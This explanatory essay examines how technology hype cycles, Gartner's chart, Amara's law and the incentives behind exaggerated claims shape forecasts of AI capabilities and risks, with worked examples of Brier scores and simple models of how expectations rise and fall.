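# How technology hype cycles shape forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

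## What hype, expectations and forecasts are

Technology forecasts are predictions of what machines will be able to do, how many people will use them and what will follow from that use. People make many of these forecasts when a technology is in fashion and attracts plenty of money and press coverage. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, has gone in and out of fashion several times since the 1950s. Funding and interest fell sharply after unmet promises in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, and such periods are called AI winters. Anyone judging a forecast of AI's abilities or dangers therefore needs a way to tell how much of it rests on evidence and how much on the mood of the time.

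The boom before the second of those winters centred on expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules that specialists supplied. Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, recalled a run of mid-1980s Fortune articles on how these programs would transform commercial computing by 1990. Industry analysts even predicted that traditional programmers would be obsolete within a decade. Instead, expert systems became another tool for programmers. Companies adopted them on a large scale only once they ran on ordinary business computers and could exchange calls with software written in COBOL, the standard business language of the day. Fosdick, himself a consultant and industry analyst, paraphrased these predictions from memory and did not name the analysts, so the exact wording is uncertain.

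The prediction that programmers would be obsolete within a decade was hype, meaning a public claim about a technology's future that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. A hyped claim can still come true. Expectations are broader and include anything people say a technology will do, or act as if it will do. They show in surveys, news coverage and conduct, as when an investor buys into a start-up that has no product. A forecast is narrower. It is a statement about the future with a date and a condition that somebody can check. The prediction about programmers has a rough date but no such condition, because nobody said how few programmers would have to remain or who would count them.

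### Gartner's chart

The best-known picture of how expectations change is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the American research and advisory firm Gartner, drew in 1995. It plots expectations over time as a single line that rises steeply to a sharp peak, drops almost as steeply into a trough, then climbs again more gently and levels off.

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes five stages. At the Technology Trigger (Gartner now writes "Innovation Trigger"), a breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws publicity, usually while only laboratory prototypes exist. The first products are expensive and awkward. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, though Linden and Fenn expected its chip eventually to cost about $5. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, start-ups crowd into the market while large companies mostly watch without buying. In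 the Trough of Disillusionment, the faults of the early products become public, press coverage turns negative, and vendors merge or fail. Less than 5 per cent of the intended users have adopted the technology by then. On the Slope of Enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear and firms learn where the technology is useful. The Plateau of Productivity begins when roughly 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted it.

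Fenn's first chart placed real technologies on this line. According to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), a cartoonist's commentary, the 1995 chart had "Information Superhighway" and "Wireless Communications" near the peak, and virtual reality and video conferencing on their way down.

Fosdick anticipated the idea in a 1992 graph that plotted a technology's publicity and its usefulness to a company's computing department as separate lines, with publicity peaking well before usefulness. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of the hype cycle, says Fenn adapted this graph for her 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fosdick also complains that Gartner took his model, often without credit. Linden and Fenn mention him only as one of several people who had noticed that hype comes before maturity. The phrase "hype cycle" was in circulation in 1995. Word Spy's dictionary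 entry *hype cycle* quotes another analyst using it in the New York Daily News that August, about the sale of shares in the browser company Netscape.

Fenn's chart has one line where Fosdick's had two, and that line joins two different kinds of curve. In their 2008 book, *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, Fenn and her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino explained that the left-hand part is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and then falls. The right-hand part is an S-curve of performance, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then with diminishing returns. The trough falls after enthusiasm has faded and before performance has improved much. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, identify the same two underlying theories. However, in an interview for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Raskino described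 the second curve as one of uptake, with a few early users, then a surge, then a tailing off. Performance and uptake may both follow S-curves, but not necessarily over the same years.

The chart is also vague about dates. In 2003 Linden and Fenn estimated that a fast technology takes two to four years to go through the cycle, a normal one five to eight, and a slow one up to two decades. They classed AI as both slow and a "phoenix" technology, one that repeatedly passes through enthusiasm and disappointment. Raskino spoke of 10 to 30 years, and Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) says that three to five years is common. So even if technologies follow the curve, a dot on it is not a forecast. Gartner's analysts also estimate each dot's time to the plateau, which is much closer to a forecast, provided that somebody measures the 30 per cent.

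### Four quantities on one axis

Gartner first labelled the vertical axis of its Hype Cycle "visibility". ITWeb's *Gartner tweaks Hype Cycle* (2009) reported that visibility had no standard unit and that analysts plotted it from indicators such as press mentions and marketing buzz. Gartner changed the label to "expectations" in 2009. Raskino told The Irish Times that visibility was only a symptom, and that the axis stood for people's belief in a technology's "future expected value". Even with the new label, it is unclear what the line's height measures, because the evidence behind it changes as a technology develops. Linden and Fenn wrote that analysts place a young technology mainly by its level of hype, and give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption once that information is available.

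Discussions of hype mix together at least four quantities that can diverge widely. Attention is how much people talk about a technology. Expectations are what they think it will do. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Adoption is how widely and deeply people use it in practice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
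| Attention: news articles a month | 40 | 200 | 260 | 30 |
| Expectations: share of hospitals that managers think will use it in five years | 30% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Capability: test sentences translated correctly | 70% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Adoption: hospitals using it every week | 1% | 3% | 6% | 15% |

In year 3 the device mistranslates a dose and a patient falls ill. The scandal drives attention to its highest point and makes expectations collapse, even though the device has improved and more hospitals are using it. In year 4 the newspapers have lost interest and the engineers have made no progress, but adoption more than doubles as hospitals finish their trials. Someone who followed only the news would have called the device a success in year 2 and a failure in year 4, nearly the reverse of what the last row shows.

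Press attention to a technology can peak before the technology is ready for serious use. IBM announced its database program DB2 in 1983 and released it in 1985. By Fosdick's account, the trade press covered it most in those two years, but it wasn't fit for serious use until 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market, and in 1992, when some 6,000 computing departments ran it, it hardly came up at database conferences. Fosdick offered DB2 as an illustration and said he could not verify his curves with numbers.

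### Amara's law

The hype cycle describes how expectations of a technology change from year to year, whereas Amara's law compares expectations with outcomes. The law is usually credited to Roy Amara, an American researcher who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Many people read the hype cycle as a drawing of this law, but opinion could rise and fall as the chart shows even if long-range forecasts were right all along.

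The law as stated is hard to refute because it does not specify how long the short run and the long run last. When a prediction fails after ten years, a believer can always answer that the long run has not started yet. A fair test would fix both lengths in advance, for example at 3 and 20 years, and collect forecasts that people made at the time for each. It would also need an agreed measure of "effect", such as the share of households using the technology or the hours of work it saves.

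The law would gain support if most three-year forecasts turned out too high and most twenty-year forecasts too low. It would lose support if the twenty-year forecasts were also too high, as one would expect for a technology that failed for good. Short-run underestimates would also count against it. Linden and Fenn give two possible examples, instant messaging and text messaging, which matured so quietly that many companies didn't notice. The result also depends heavily on which technologies a researcher chooses. Starting from inventions that everybody uses today excludes the failures, so the long-run forecasts will look too low almost regardless of what the forecasters believed.

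### How to judge a forecast

A forecast needs a condition specific enough that two people who disagree about the technology would agree on whether it had been met. If the analysts of the 1980s had given a 60 per cent probability that the official count of programmers in the United States would fall to less than half its 1985 level by the end of 1995, anyone could later have checked whether it did.

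A single outcome cannot show whether a 60 per cent forecast was good, since events with that probability fail to happen four times in ten. Judging this requires many forecasts and a check of their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 60 per cent chance, about 60 per cent of them happen. If a group's 80 per cent predictions come true only half the time, the group is overconfident. Good calibration alone is not enough, though. If one new product in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gives every product a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose between the products.

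The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, (*p* − *o*)², and average the results over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a published score uses.)

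Take the hospital interpreter again, and two people who at the end of year 2 answer three questions about the end of year 4.

| Question | Outcome | Enthusiast: probability | Squared gap | Sceptic: probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% of test sentences correct? | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| At least 10% of hospitals using it weekly? | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
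| At least 50% of hospitals using it weekly? | No (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.17 | | 0.15 |

The sceptic wins narrowly. The enthusiast did better on the first two questions but very badly on the third, because the boom had led them from a sound view of the device to a poor view of how fast hospitals change. If half the hospitals had adopted the device, the enthusiast would have won, with a score of 0.04 to the sceptic's 0.42. Three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck, and these three aren't even independent, because they all concern one device. Any set of forecasts about one technology in one boom has the same weakness, since a single shared mistake can spoil them all.

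### From capability to risk

The first question in the table is a forecast of capability. A forecast of risk also requires the chance that people use the capability in a way that could do harm, the chance that harm follows, and the size of that harm. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the interpreter becomes good enough to sell for use without a human interpreter present. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that hospitals use it that way. If they do, there is a 0.1 chance of a serious failure within the year, which would injure 20 patients. The chance of the failure by this route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5 per cent, and the expected harm is 0.045 × 20, or 0.9 patients injured.

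Two people can agree on how capable AI systems will be and still differ tenfold on how much harm they will cause. For example, to predict the damage from AI systems that find flaws in software, a forecaster has to estimate how well the systems will find flaws, who will use them for attacks, how quickly defenders will repair the flaws, and what the successful attacks will cost.

Risk also does not always rise with capability. A better interpreter makes fewer mistakes, so each use is less likely to cause harm, though it may also lead more hospitals to do without human staff. Hype can add to the danger, because a hospital that believes the publicity of year 2 may rely on a device that still gets one sentence in five wrong. A sceptic who correctly doubts the device's capability could therefore still badly misjudge its risk.

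Forecasts of rare harms are also much harder to score. If one person puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, another puts it at 5 per cent, and no disaster happens that year, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025. The scores differ by only 0.0024 even though the forecasts differ fivefold, and it would take something like a hundred comparable cases to show which forecast was nearer the truth.

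## Testing whether technologies follow the hype curve

If most technologies follow Gartner's curve, anyone who knows where AI stands on it also knows roughly what comes next. Gartner's Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that most technologies would "inevitably" go through over-enthusiasm and disappointment, because people react to different technologies in the same way. They were less sure that technologies would then recover, although the curve shows no other outcome. Their report mentions technologies that became obsolete before reaching the plateau, and "ghost" technologies, which worked but which too few people wanted. Gartner also warns on its website that some innovations "fall off along the way".

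### What a fair test needs

A fair test follows technologies that were identified before anyone knew how they would turn out. For example, a researcher could list every new technology that a trade magazine covered in 2000 and follow them all to 2025. Choosing only today's successes would bias the result, as it would in a test of Amara's law, and choosing only famous crashes would leave out technologies that succeeded quietly.

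The researcher also needs a measure of expectations that is independent of the curve. According to *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), a mathematical paper on hype curves, earlier studies had used news coverage, counts of scientific publications and web searches. These mostly measure attention. Surveys and dated forecasts come closer to measuring expectations, but few go back far enough. Article counts also need to be corrected for the size of the archive, because if a newspaper database doubles in size, interest in almost everything will seem to grow.

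A researcher testing the hype curve must specify which shapes would count against it. Nearly any irregular line has a high point with a lower one after it, so the rule has to state how large the fall and the recovery must be. It might require a technology's share of news articles to triple within five years, drop by at least half, and then regain half of what it lost while adoption passes 30 per cent. A rise without such a fall, or a fall with no recovery within 20 years, would count as a failure of the model. It would also help to apply the rule to random computer-generated series, to see how often chance alone produces the shape.

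Fitting a formula to the data is no substitute for such a rule. Gartner's curve combines a bell curve with an S-curve, so one could write expectations at time *t* as

E(*t*) = *a* × B(*t*) + *c* × S(*t*)

where B is the bell curve, S is the S-curve, and *a* and *c* set their sizes. If *c* is zero, the formula describes a boom with no recovery. If *a* is zero, it describes a steady rise with no disappointment. There is no trough either if the S-curve rises early enough to fill the gap that the bell curve leaves. A researcher who may choose the sizes and dates freely for each technology can therefore fit histories that have nothing in common, and a close fit says little about whether a technology followed the hype cycle.

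The test also has to run for a long time. Customer relationship management, the methods and software companies use to keep track of customers, first appeared in the 1980s. Raskino told The Irish Times that it spent about 20 years in the cycle and left it around 2005. A study that ended in 1995 could easily have counted it as a failure. Linden and Fenn themselves listed video on demand among the ghosts in 2003, and streaming has since made it an ordinary way to watch television. A careful study would report such cases as unresolved at its closing date rather than as failures.

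The best-known tests of the hype cycle fall well short of this standard, mainly because they take their technologies, and often their measure of progress, from Gartner's own charts. The 2014 paper reported that researchers had had little success verifying the model. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) still found that few studies had validated it systematically.

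### Reviews of Gartner's charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, found no review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He tracked where each technology appeared from year to year on Gartner's annual chart of emerging technologies, starting in 1995. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Few of the technologies went through a recognisable hype cycle, and most of the important technologies that people adopted after 2000 did not appear on the charts early in their adoption.

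The technologies on the 1995 chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost finished but, as Mullany notes, took decades longer to mature. *Worth Reading* (2020), a short note on a blog about computer networks, lists some of his other lessons: many technologies die, some make progress without attracting attention, and sometimes people have the right idea but build it badly.

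Mullany's review is stronger evidence against Gartner's charts than against the curve. A technology that Gartner's analysts overlooked may still have had a peak and a trough. But the omissions matter a great deal to planners who buy the charts to decide when to invest. Mullany also worked alone and judged the outcomes with hindsight. Another reader might sort some of the technologies differently, particularly where Gartner had renamed an entry or merged it with another.

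The Economist's August 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work. Its journalists concluded that the full cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, is "a rarity", and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through it. Many others come into wide use without these swings. The journalists also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never rise again.

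Together these figures suggest that only about half of technologies enter the trough, the period of disappointment that Linden and Fenn called inevitable. Out of 100 technologies, 20 complete the cycle. If those 20 are the 40 per cent that recover from the trough, then 50 must have entered it and 30 stayed there. The other 50 either never slumped or had not yet done so when The Economist looked. This rough estimate assumes that both figures describe the same set of technologies and that "rising again" means reaching widespread adoption.

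Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also searched Gartner's technology databases for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, and reported "incongruences" in the company's reports. They still suggested that researchers look for those three patterns within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. That seems sensible, since expectations can overshoot and collapse without following any fixed sequence afterwards.

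Technologies also differ in ways that make a single sequence unlikely. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared three cases to explain why hype takes different shapes in different settings, which no theory did at the time. The cases were telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy (treating disease by changing a patient's genes) and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance and need less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. A household could try an internet call in an afternoon, but a gene therapy must go through years of clinical trials before most patients can have it, and engineers have to build something useful from a superconducting material. It would be surprising if expectations of all three rose and fell on the same timetable. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each shape is, though,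 and van Lente and colleagues called their comparison a first step towards a theory.

### How Gartner's analysts place a technology

By a 2021 count, Gartner's analysts had placed nearly 2,000 technologies on more than 100 charts. The value of these charts as data depends on how the analysts decide where each technology goes. Fenn and several colleagues have described the procedure in interviews with academic researchers. An analyst collects financial forecasts and estimates of market penetration, listens to vendors, talks to clients, follows the press and may check Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. Analysts have no formula for turning this material into a position on the curve, and one called the final decision a "judgment call".

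Each dot on the chart can have its own analyst, who has to defend its position to the others. One analyst recalled being responsible for four or five of about 25 dots and haggling over them in regular conference calls. The same analyst thought that 50 or 60 people argued over a typical chart, and that as many as 400 could have a part in one of the largest. Colleagues asked for evidence even where it was hard to find. This scrutiny is a safeguard, because the analysts know that they tend to overrate the technologies they study. But some said that inexperienced colleagues felt they had to move their dots every year, whether or not anything had changed. Analysts who read the same press and hear the same vendors may also share the same mistakes, and they place the dots by debate rather than measurement.

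The analysts also choose what to leave out. Space on a chart is limited, and they fill it with technologies they consider relevant to Gartner's clients, who are mostly organisations that buy technology. Some entries stayed for so many years that the analysts called them "perennial favourites", which left less room for new ones. One analyst said that Gartner now removes a technology after three years at most.

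The smartphone was Gartner's best-known omission. Gerard points out that it first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, without having appeared at the peak. An analyst recalled that many people had laughed at the idea and asked who would pay for such a thing. Gartner's senior analysts now tell new colleagues to "remember the smartphone".

Another of their rules, one analyst explained, is that if a dot is too far along the curve, Gartner leaves it there until the market catches up, because moving it back would mean admitting the error. The company doesn't always follow this rule. In 2024 it moved two kinds of AI service backwards, and Gartner (2026) describes some entries on its latest AI chart as "repositioned".

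### What the charts can and cannot show

Because of these habits, Gartner's charts are weak evidence that technologies follow the curve. Suppose interest in a technology grows steadily for ten years and nobody is disappointed. An analyst cannot record that history, because every position on the chart lies on the curve. The analyst might reasonably put the technology on the Slope of Enlightenment, and a researcher who later reads the chart would assume it had already been through a peak and a trough. If dots also move only to the right, a series of charts will show technologies advancing along the curve almost regardless of what happened to them.

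The same charts can also make the curve look worse than it is. With a limit of three years, a technology that takes the normal five to eight could not complete the cycle on one chart, and a researcher might count it as dead when it vanished partway. Analysts may also drop an entry because it has split in two, merged with another or become a feature of a larger product. Machine learning and statistical regression, for instance, merged in the 1990s to become data mining. When Gartner abruptly removed "Big Data", some commentators wondered whether the technology had progressed more slowly than people had expected. It is unclear how many of the disappearances in Mullany's sample have such harmless explanations.

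A researcher has to decide what counts as one technology. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought that speech recognition in call centres might be on the Slope of Enlightenment while speech recognition on desktop computers was still in the trough. A researcher could therefore record 2003 as a recovery or a slump for speech recognition, depending on which use they tracked.

Gartner's charts can also affect the events they describe. One analyst said some large American banks based their innovation spending partly on the charts, and another said vendors sometimes changed their plans to suit them. One analyst also remembered clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance quickly, but then could not use it. If a favourable position on a chart brings in money and customers, some technologies may progress partly because Gartner predicted they would.

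The main evidence for the curve is a study of 151 technologies by Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), *Picking the ICT technology winners*. Truong writes that it showed most of the technologies moving through all five stages before they won wide acceptance. The sample is large, and it covers ten years of charts, from 2008 to 2017, so readers can follow individual entries over time. But the study's purpose was to find likely winners. Kaivo-oja and colleagues ranked the technologies by their entries on the charts, calculated six indexes from the data, and looked for outliers and for "weak signals", early hints of change. They mention no comparison between each technology's path and the curve in their summary of the results.

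Kaivo-oja and colleagues' top ten also fits poorly with Truong's description. Augmented reality came first, human augmentation second, quantum computing third and autonomous vehicles sixth. Quantum computers were far from ordinary commercial use in 2017, so a high rank cannot mean that a technology had completed the cycle. Even if the study had found that most entries moved from left to right, Gartner's rules could have produced that result. Truong's study of generative AI uses Twitter posts, which come from outside Gartner, but it covers a single group of products that is far too young to show the whole cycle.

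This evidence does not rule out the hype cycle for particular technologies, but it does count against treating the curve as the normal pattern. The negative results deserve somewhat more weight than the positive ones, because the reviewers struggled to find complete cycles even in records that contained only technologies Gartner had placed on the curve. A test that used news archives or old surveys, and a list of technologies from outside Gartner, would be much more convincing, whether or not it supported the curve.

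### The odds of leaving the trough

Forecasters can still take a rough starting figure from this work. The Economist's estimate gives a technology that has just fallen into the trough about a 40 per cent chance of ever reaching widespread adoption, whereas the drawn curve implies that it certainly will. The 40 per cent figure is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster compares with the new one.

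If 40 per cent of such technologies recover, a forecaster who always says 100 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.60, because six forecasts in ten will be completely wrong. Someone who always says 40 per cent will score 0.24. That is a large improvement, but it is hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50 per cent to everything. The base rate stops a forecaster from trusting the hype curve but does little else. To do better, the forecaster needs evidence about the specific technology, such as whether its performance is still improving and whether its first buyers are buying again.

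Even the 40 per cent figure depends on which technologies appeared on the charts and what happened to them after they left. The table starts with 50 technologies in the trough, a number derived from The Economist's estimates, and then changes that number in two hypothetical ways.

| | Entered the trough | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Add 25 failures that never made it onto a chart | 75 | 20 | 27% |
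| Reclassify 10 "failures" that recovered after leaving the charts | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Make both changes | 75 | 30 | 40% |

The rate is probably subject to errors in both directions. Gartner's analysts look for technologies that matter to large organisations, so they probably miss many that excited a few investors and collapsed before any big company took an interest. Including those would lower the rate. If dots rarely move backwards, a technology that recovered and then slumped again may also still be counted as a success. The rate may be too low because Gartner dropped some technologies too early, others came back under another name, and some slow ones that were still in the trough in 2024 may yet recover. Including any successful technologies that Gartner noticed only after their slump would also raise the rate. Nobody has measured how large these errors are, so there is no good reason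 to assume that they cancel out as neatly as they do in the last row.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If the sample really did contain 50 technologies in the trough, the usual margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, without accounting for selection bias. A forecaster could reasonably start with an estimate anywhere between about 25 and 60 per cent, and should revise it substantially if there is good evidence about the particular case.

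Whether AI follows the hype curve also depends on what counts as the technology. The field recovered from both of its winters, but expert systems did not regain their old standing, and by 2003 Linden and Fenn listed them among the 1980s AI technologies that had shrunk to niche uses. The slump of the late 1980s therefore ended in recovery if the technology is AI, but in failure if it is expert systems. Similarly, a prediction that AI will recover from a future slump could be right about the field but wrong about the products, companies and methods that people now call AI.

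## Finding what drives expectations up and down

Few technologies complete Gartner's curve, but expectations for many climb too high and then collapse. A collapse may mean that the technology has failed, that people are correcting an earlier mistake, or that investors have moved on to something else. Delays in getting information, the money that promises attract, and the rewards for bold claims can all change expectations while the technology stays the same.

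### Reacting to old information

Delay alone can produce a boom and a slump. Suppose that a technology's true worth is 100, in some unit, and never changes. People start out expecting nothing from it. In each period they adjust their expectations by 30 per cent of the gap between the technology's worth and what they expected three periods before, because the articles, surveys and sales figures they rely on are out of date. If E(*t*) stands for expectations in period *t*, the rule is

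E(*t*) = E(*t* − 1) + 0.3 × (100 − E(*t* − 3))

with E = 0 up to *t* = 0.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | 30 | 60 | 90 | 111 | 123 | 126 | 116 | 101 | 94 | 100 |

By period 3 expectations have reached 90, and people with current information would add only 3 points in the next period. But people are still reacting to period 1, when expectations were 30, so they add 21 and overshoot 100. Expectations peak at 126 in period 6. People react to bad news with the same delay, so they keep lowering their expectations even after those have fallen below 100. Expectations reach a low of about 94 in period 13, then return to 100 with only very small further swings.

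If people used the previous period's figure instead, expectations would go 30, 51, 66 and so on towards 100 without ever passing it. The worst booms occur when people react strongly to old information. With the longer delay, a reaction strength of 0.1 instead of 0.3 produces no overshoot, while 0.7 makes every swing larger than the last.

This rule is only an illustration. It guarantees a recovery because it keeps the technology's worth at 100 and assumes that people eventually learn that worth correctly. If the worth were 20, expectations would peak at about 25 and settle at 20, and the graph would have the same shape. Someone who saw only the rise and fall could not tell a minor technology from a major one.

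### Published models of the curve

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, use the mathematics of queues to explain what causes the delay. Their model represents the strength of expectations about a new technology as the number of opinions in a pool. New opinions, all enthusiastic, join the pool at a steady rate, and experts remove opinions one at a time, oldest first. If an opinion has waited less than a set time, the expert returns it to the pool as a new, enthusiastic one. If it has waited longer, it has become sceptical because there has been time to notice the technology's faults, and the expert discards it.

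Suppose ten opinions arrive each week, the experts can read 15, and an opinion turns sceptical after eight weeks. At first the experts put back everything they read, so the pool grows by ten a week. In week 12 it holds 120, and an opinion that joins then will wait eight weeks and turn sceptical. The experts reach that opinion in week 20, when the pool has grown to 200. From then on they discard 15 opinions a week while only ten arrive, and the pool shrinks to 80 by week 44.

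The fall of 120 equals the experts' reading speed multiplied by the eight weeks. This is Hashemi and colleagues' general formula for the height of the swing. The swing's length also grows in proportion to the time that faults take to appear. If they are right, gene therapy should have a larger and longer boom than internet telephone calls, whose faults show up much sooner. They did not test this or fit the model to any real technology. Their model also leaves out improvements in the technology, so it has no recovery like the one Gartner draws. If the model kept running, the pool would begin another boom.

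Hashemi and colleagues also worked out how soon an investor could tell that a boom had ended. The investor watches a noisy measure of expectations and sells when its growth seems to have slowed. A more sensitive rule detects the peak earlier but gives more false signals. By their formula, a rule that gives one false signal in 100 units of time detects a real peak about 3 units late on average, and a rule that gives one in 1,000 units detects it about 5.5 units late. Making false signals ten times rarer adds only about 2.5 units of delay, although the unit is longer if the data are noisier or the slowdown is smaller. The formula assumes steady growth with random noise of constant size, and press coverage of a fashionable technology is unlikely to fit that pattern.

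*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 study, uses system dynamics, a method for simulating loops of cause and effect. In its model, expectations follow the technology's performance, but the media amplify them. Adoption leads to reinvestment, which improves the technology quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears its limits. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshot, adoption slowed when performance disappointed people, and expectations and adoption both recovered as the technology improved. The depth and timing of the slump depended heavily on how strongly the media responded, how slowly people adjusted their expectations and how fast the technology improved. The planned comparison with industry data has not yet been done.

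Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery, whether or not the technology matures or spreads. *Sociological Cycles* (2023) likens society to an electrical circuit in which the gap between appearance and reality makes opinion swing. In the simplest version of this model, the swings never stop. Opinion settles on a plateau only if people learn from the swings or if something like electrical resistance damps them.

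These models produce similar curves from different causes, so a forecaster cannot infer the cause from the curve. A slump in expectations of AI would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving, and a revival weak evidence that it had matured. To draw either conclusion, a forecaster needs direct measurements of what the systems can do.

### Promises that change their own odds

The toy rule and the queueing model both assume that expectations cannot affect a technology. But according to an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), researchers in the "sociology of expectations" have argued for more than 20 years that excitement brings in money and skilled people. These can then help make the technology's promise come true.

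Suppose that a project's chance of success is 10 per cent plus half of the chance people believe it has, because belief brings in funding. If a famous engineer convinces everyone that the chance is 60 per cent, the actual chance rises to 40 per cent. That is four times what it would be if nobody believed in the project, but the engineer's forecast is still too high. Only a forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If people instead decide that the project is hopeless, its chance drops to 10 per cent, and if it fails, the doubters will appear to have been right.

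The AI winters are harder to interpret because funders withdrew money after disappointing results, which made more disappointing results likely. The slow progress that followed is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the methods of the time could not have worked. In a boom, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake by treating investment as evidence that a promise is sound. If investors put in money because they believed the promise, treating their money as further support counts the same optimism twice. It is better to estimate what the money will buy, such as more computing power or more experiments, and how much that is likely to help.

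Imitation strengthens the loop. Hashemi and colleagues summarise the "social bubble hypothesis" of Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes. Under this hypothesis, enthusiasts copy and encourage one another until far more people back an innovation than would have done so alone. Hashemi and colleagues also describe a stock market model by Sornette and Georges Harras. In that model, a bubble begins with a chance run of good news, which traders magnify by following one another, so a boom can become large without a major discovery.

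Promises can also commit people to one approach. A company that has raised money to build one product cannot easily admit that another would be better, and its engineers may have trained for years in the method it promised to use. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, warns that hype can restrict research to a few favoured directions. If that happens, the failure of one method can set back a whole field because nobody has funded the alternatives.

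Sometimes the people making the promise change it to suit those who control the money. The innovation scholars Pollock and Williams describe Juvo, a financial technology company that first offered a digital identity to people with little access to banks. Influential industry analysts took no notice. Juvo then described its product as "financial identity as a service", which fitted the analysts' categories, and later won their endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. One success is not enough to show that the new description caused the partnership, but it fits what Gartner's own analysts said about vendors who change their plans to suit the charts.

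*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on the comparison by van Lente and colleagues to argue that technologies with vague uses recover more easily from disappointment, because their backers can change the application or the name. The promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can, is so broad that no single failed product can discredit it. This breadth also makes the promise hard to test.

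### What people gain from a claim

Delay and feedback can mislead people even when they are all trying to be accurate, but many people who talk about new technologies are paid for something other than accuracy.

Start-up founders have an incentive to exaggerate. An essay on hype in Tech Policy Press says that start-up training programmes teach founders to overstate the size of their market and the readiness of their product, and that many investors urge them to do so. Suppose a founder privately sees a 10 per cent chance of having a product ready in two years. Promising it by then brings in $5 million, and breaking the promise costs $1 million in lost reputation. On average, the promise is worth $5 million minus 0.9 × $1 million, or $4.1 million, while admitting the doubt brings in nothing. Honesty would pay better only if a broken promise cost more than about $5.6 million.

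Brier scores, where lower is better, reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who privately gives an event a 10 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.90 for claiming certainty and 0.09 for saying 10 per cent. The same person might claim certainty to investors and say 10 per cent in a forecasting tournament, and only the tournament answer would be of much use to anyone else.

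Investors can profit from a claim they don't believe. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that share traders try to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. Someone who thinks a start-up is overpriced may still buy a stake and praise the company in public if a later buyer is likely to pay more. Investment is therefore an imperfect measure of whether people expect a technology to work, because some investors are counting on other people to expect it.

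Researchers compete for some of the same money. Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" to describe how researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is, and play down its faults, when funders offer plenty of money but want quick results. In one of her examples, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and used the inflated result in its marketing. Benchmark scores can therefore be hype too if only the people selling the system have checked them.

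Industry analysts earn their fees from clients who want to know what is coming next, and a company such as Gartner needs technologies to put on its charts. A participant in a Tech Policy Press discussion explained that journalists who want clicks have good reason to repeat grand statements by famous executives. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT and similar chatbots became so hyped by examining company websites, statements by well-known technology figures and New York Times articles. He concluded that promoters and the press increased each other's excitement. News coverage therefore partly repeats what companies have said, so multiple articles about one announcement are not independent evidence.

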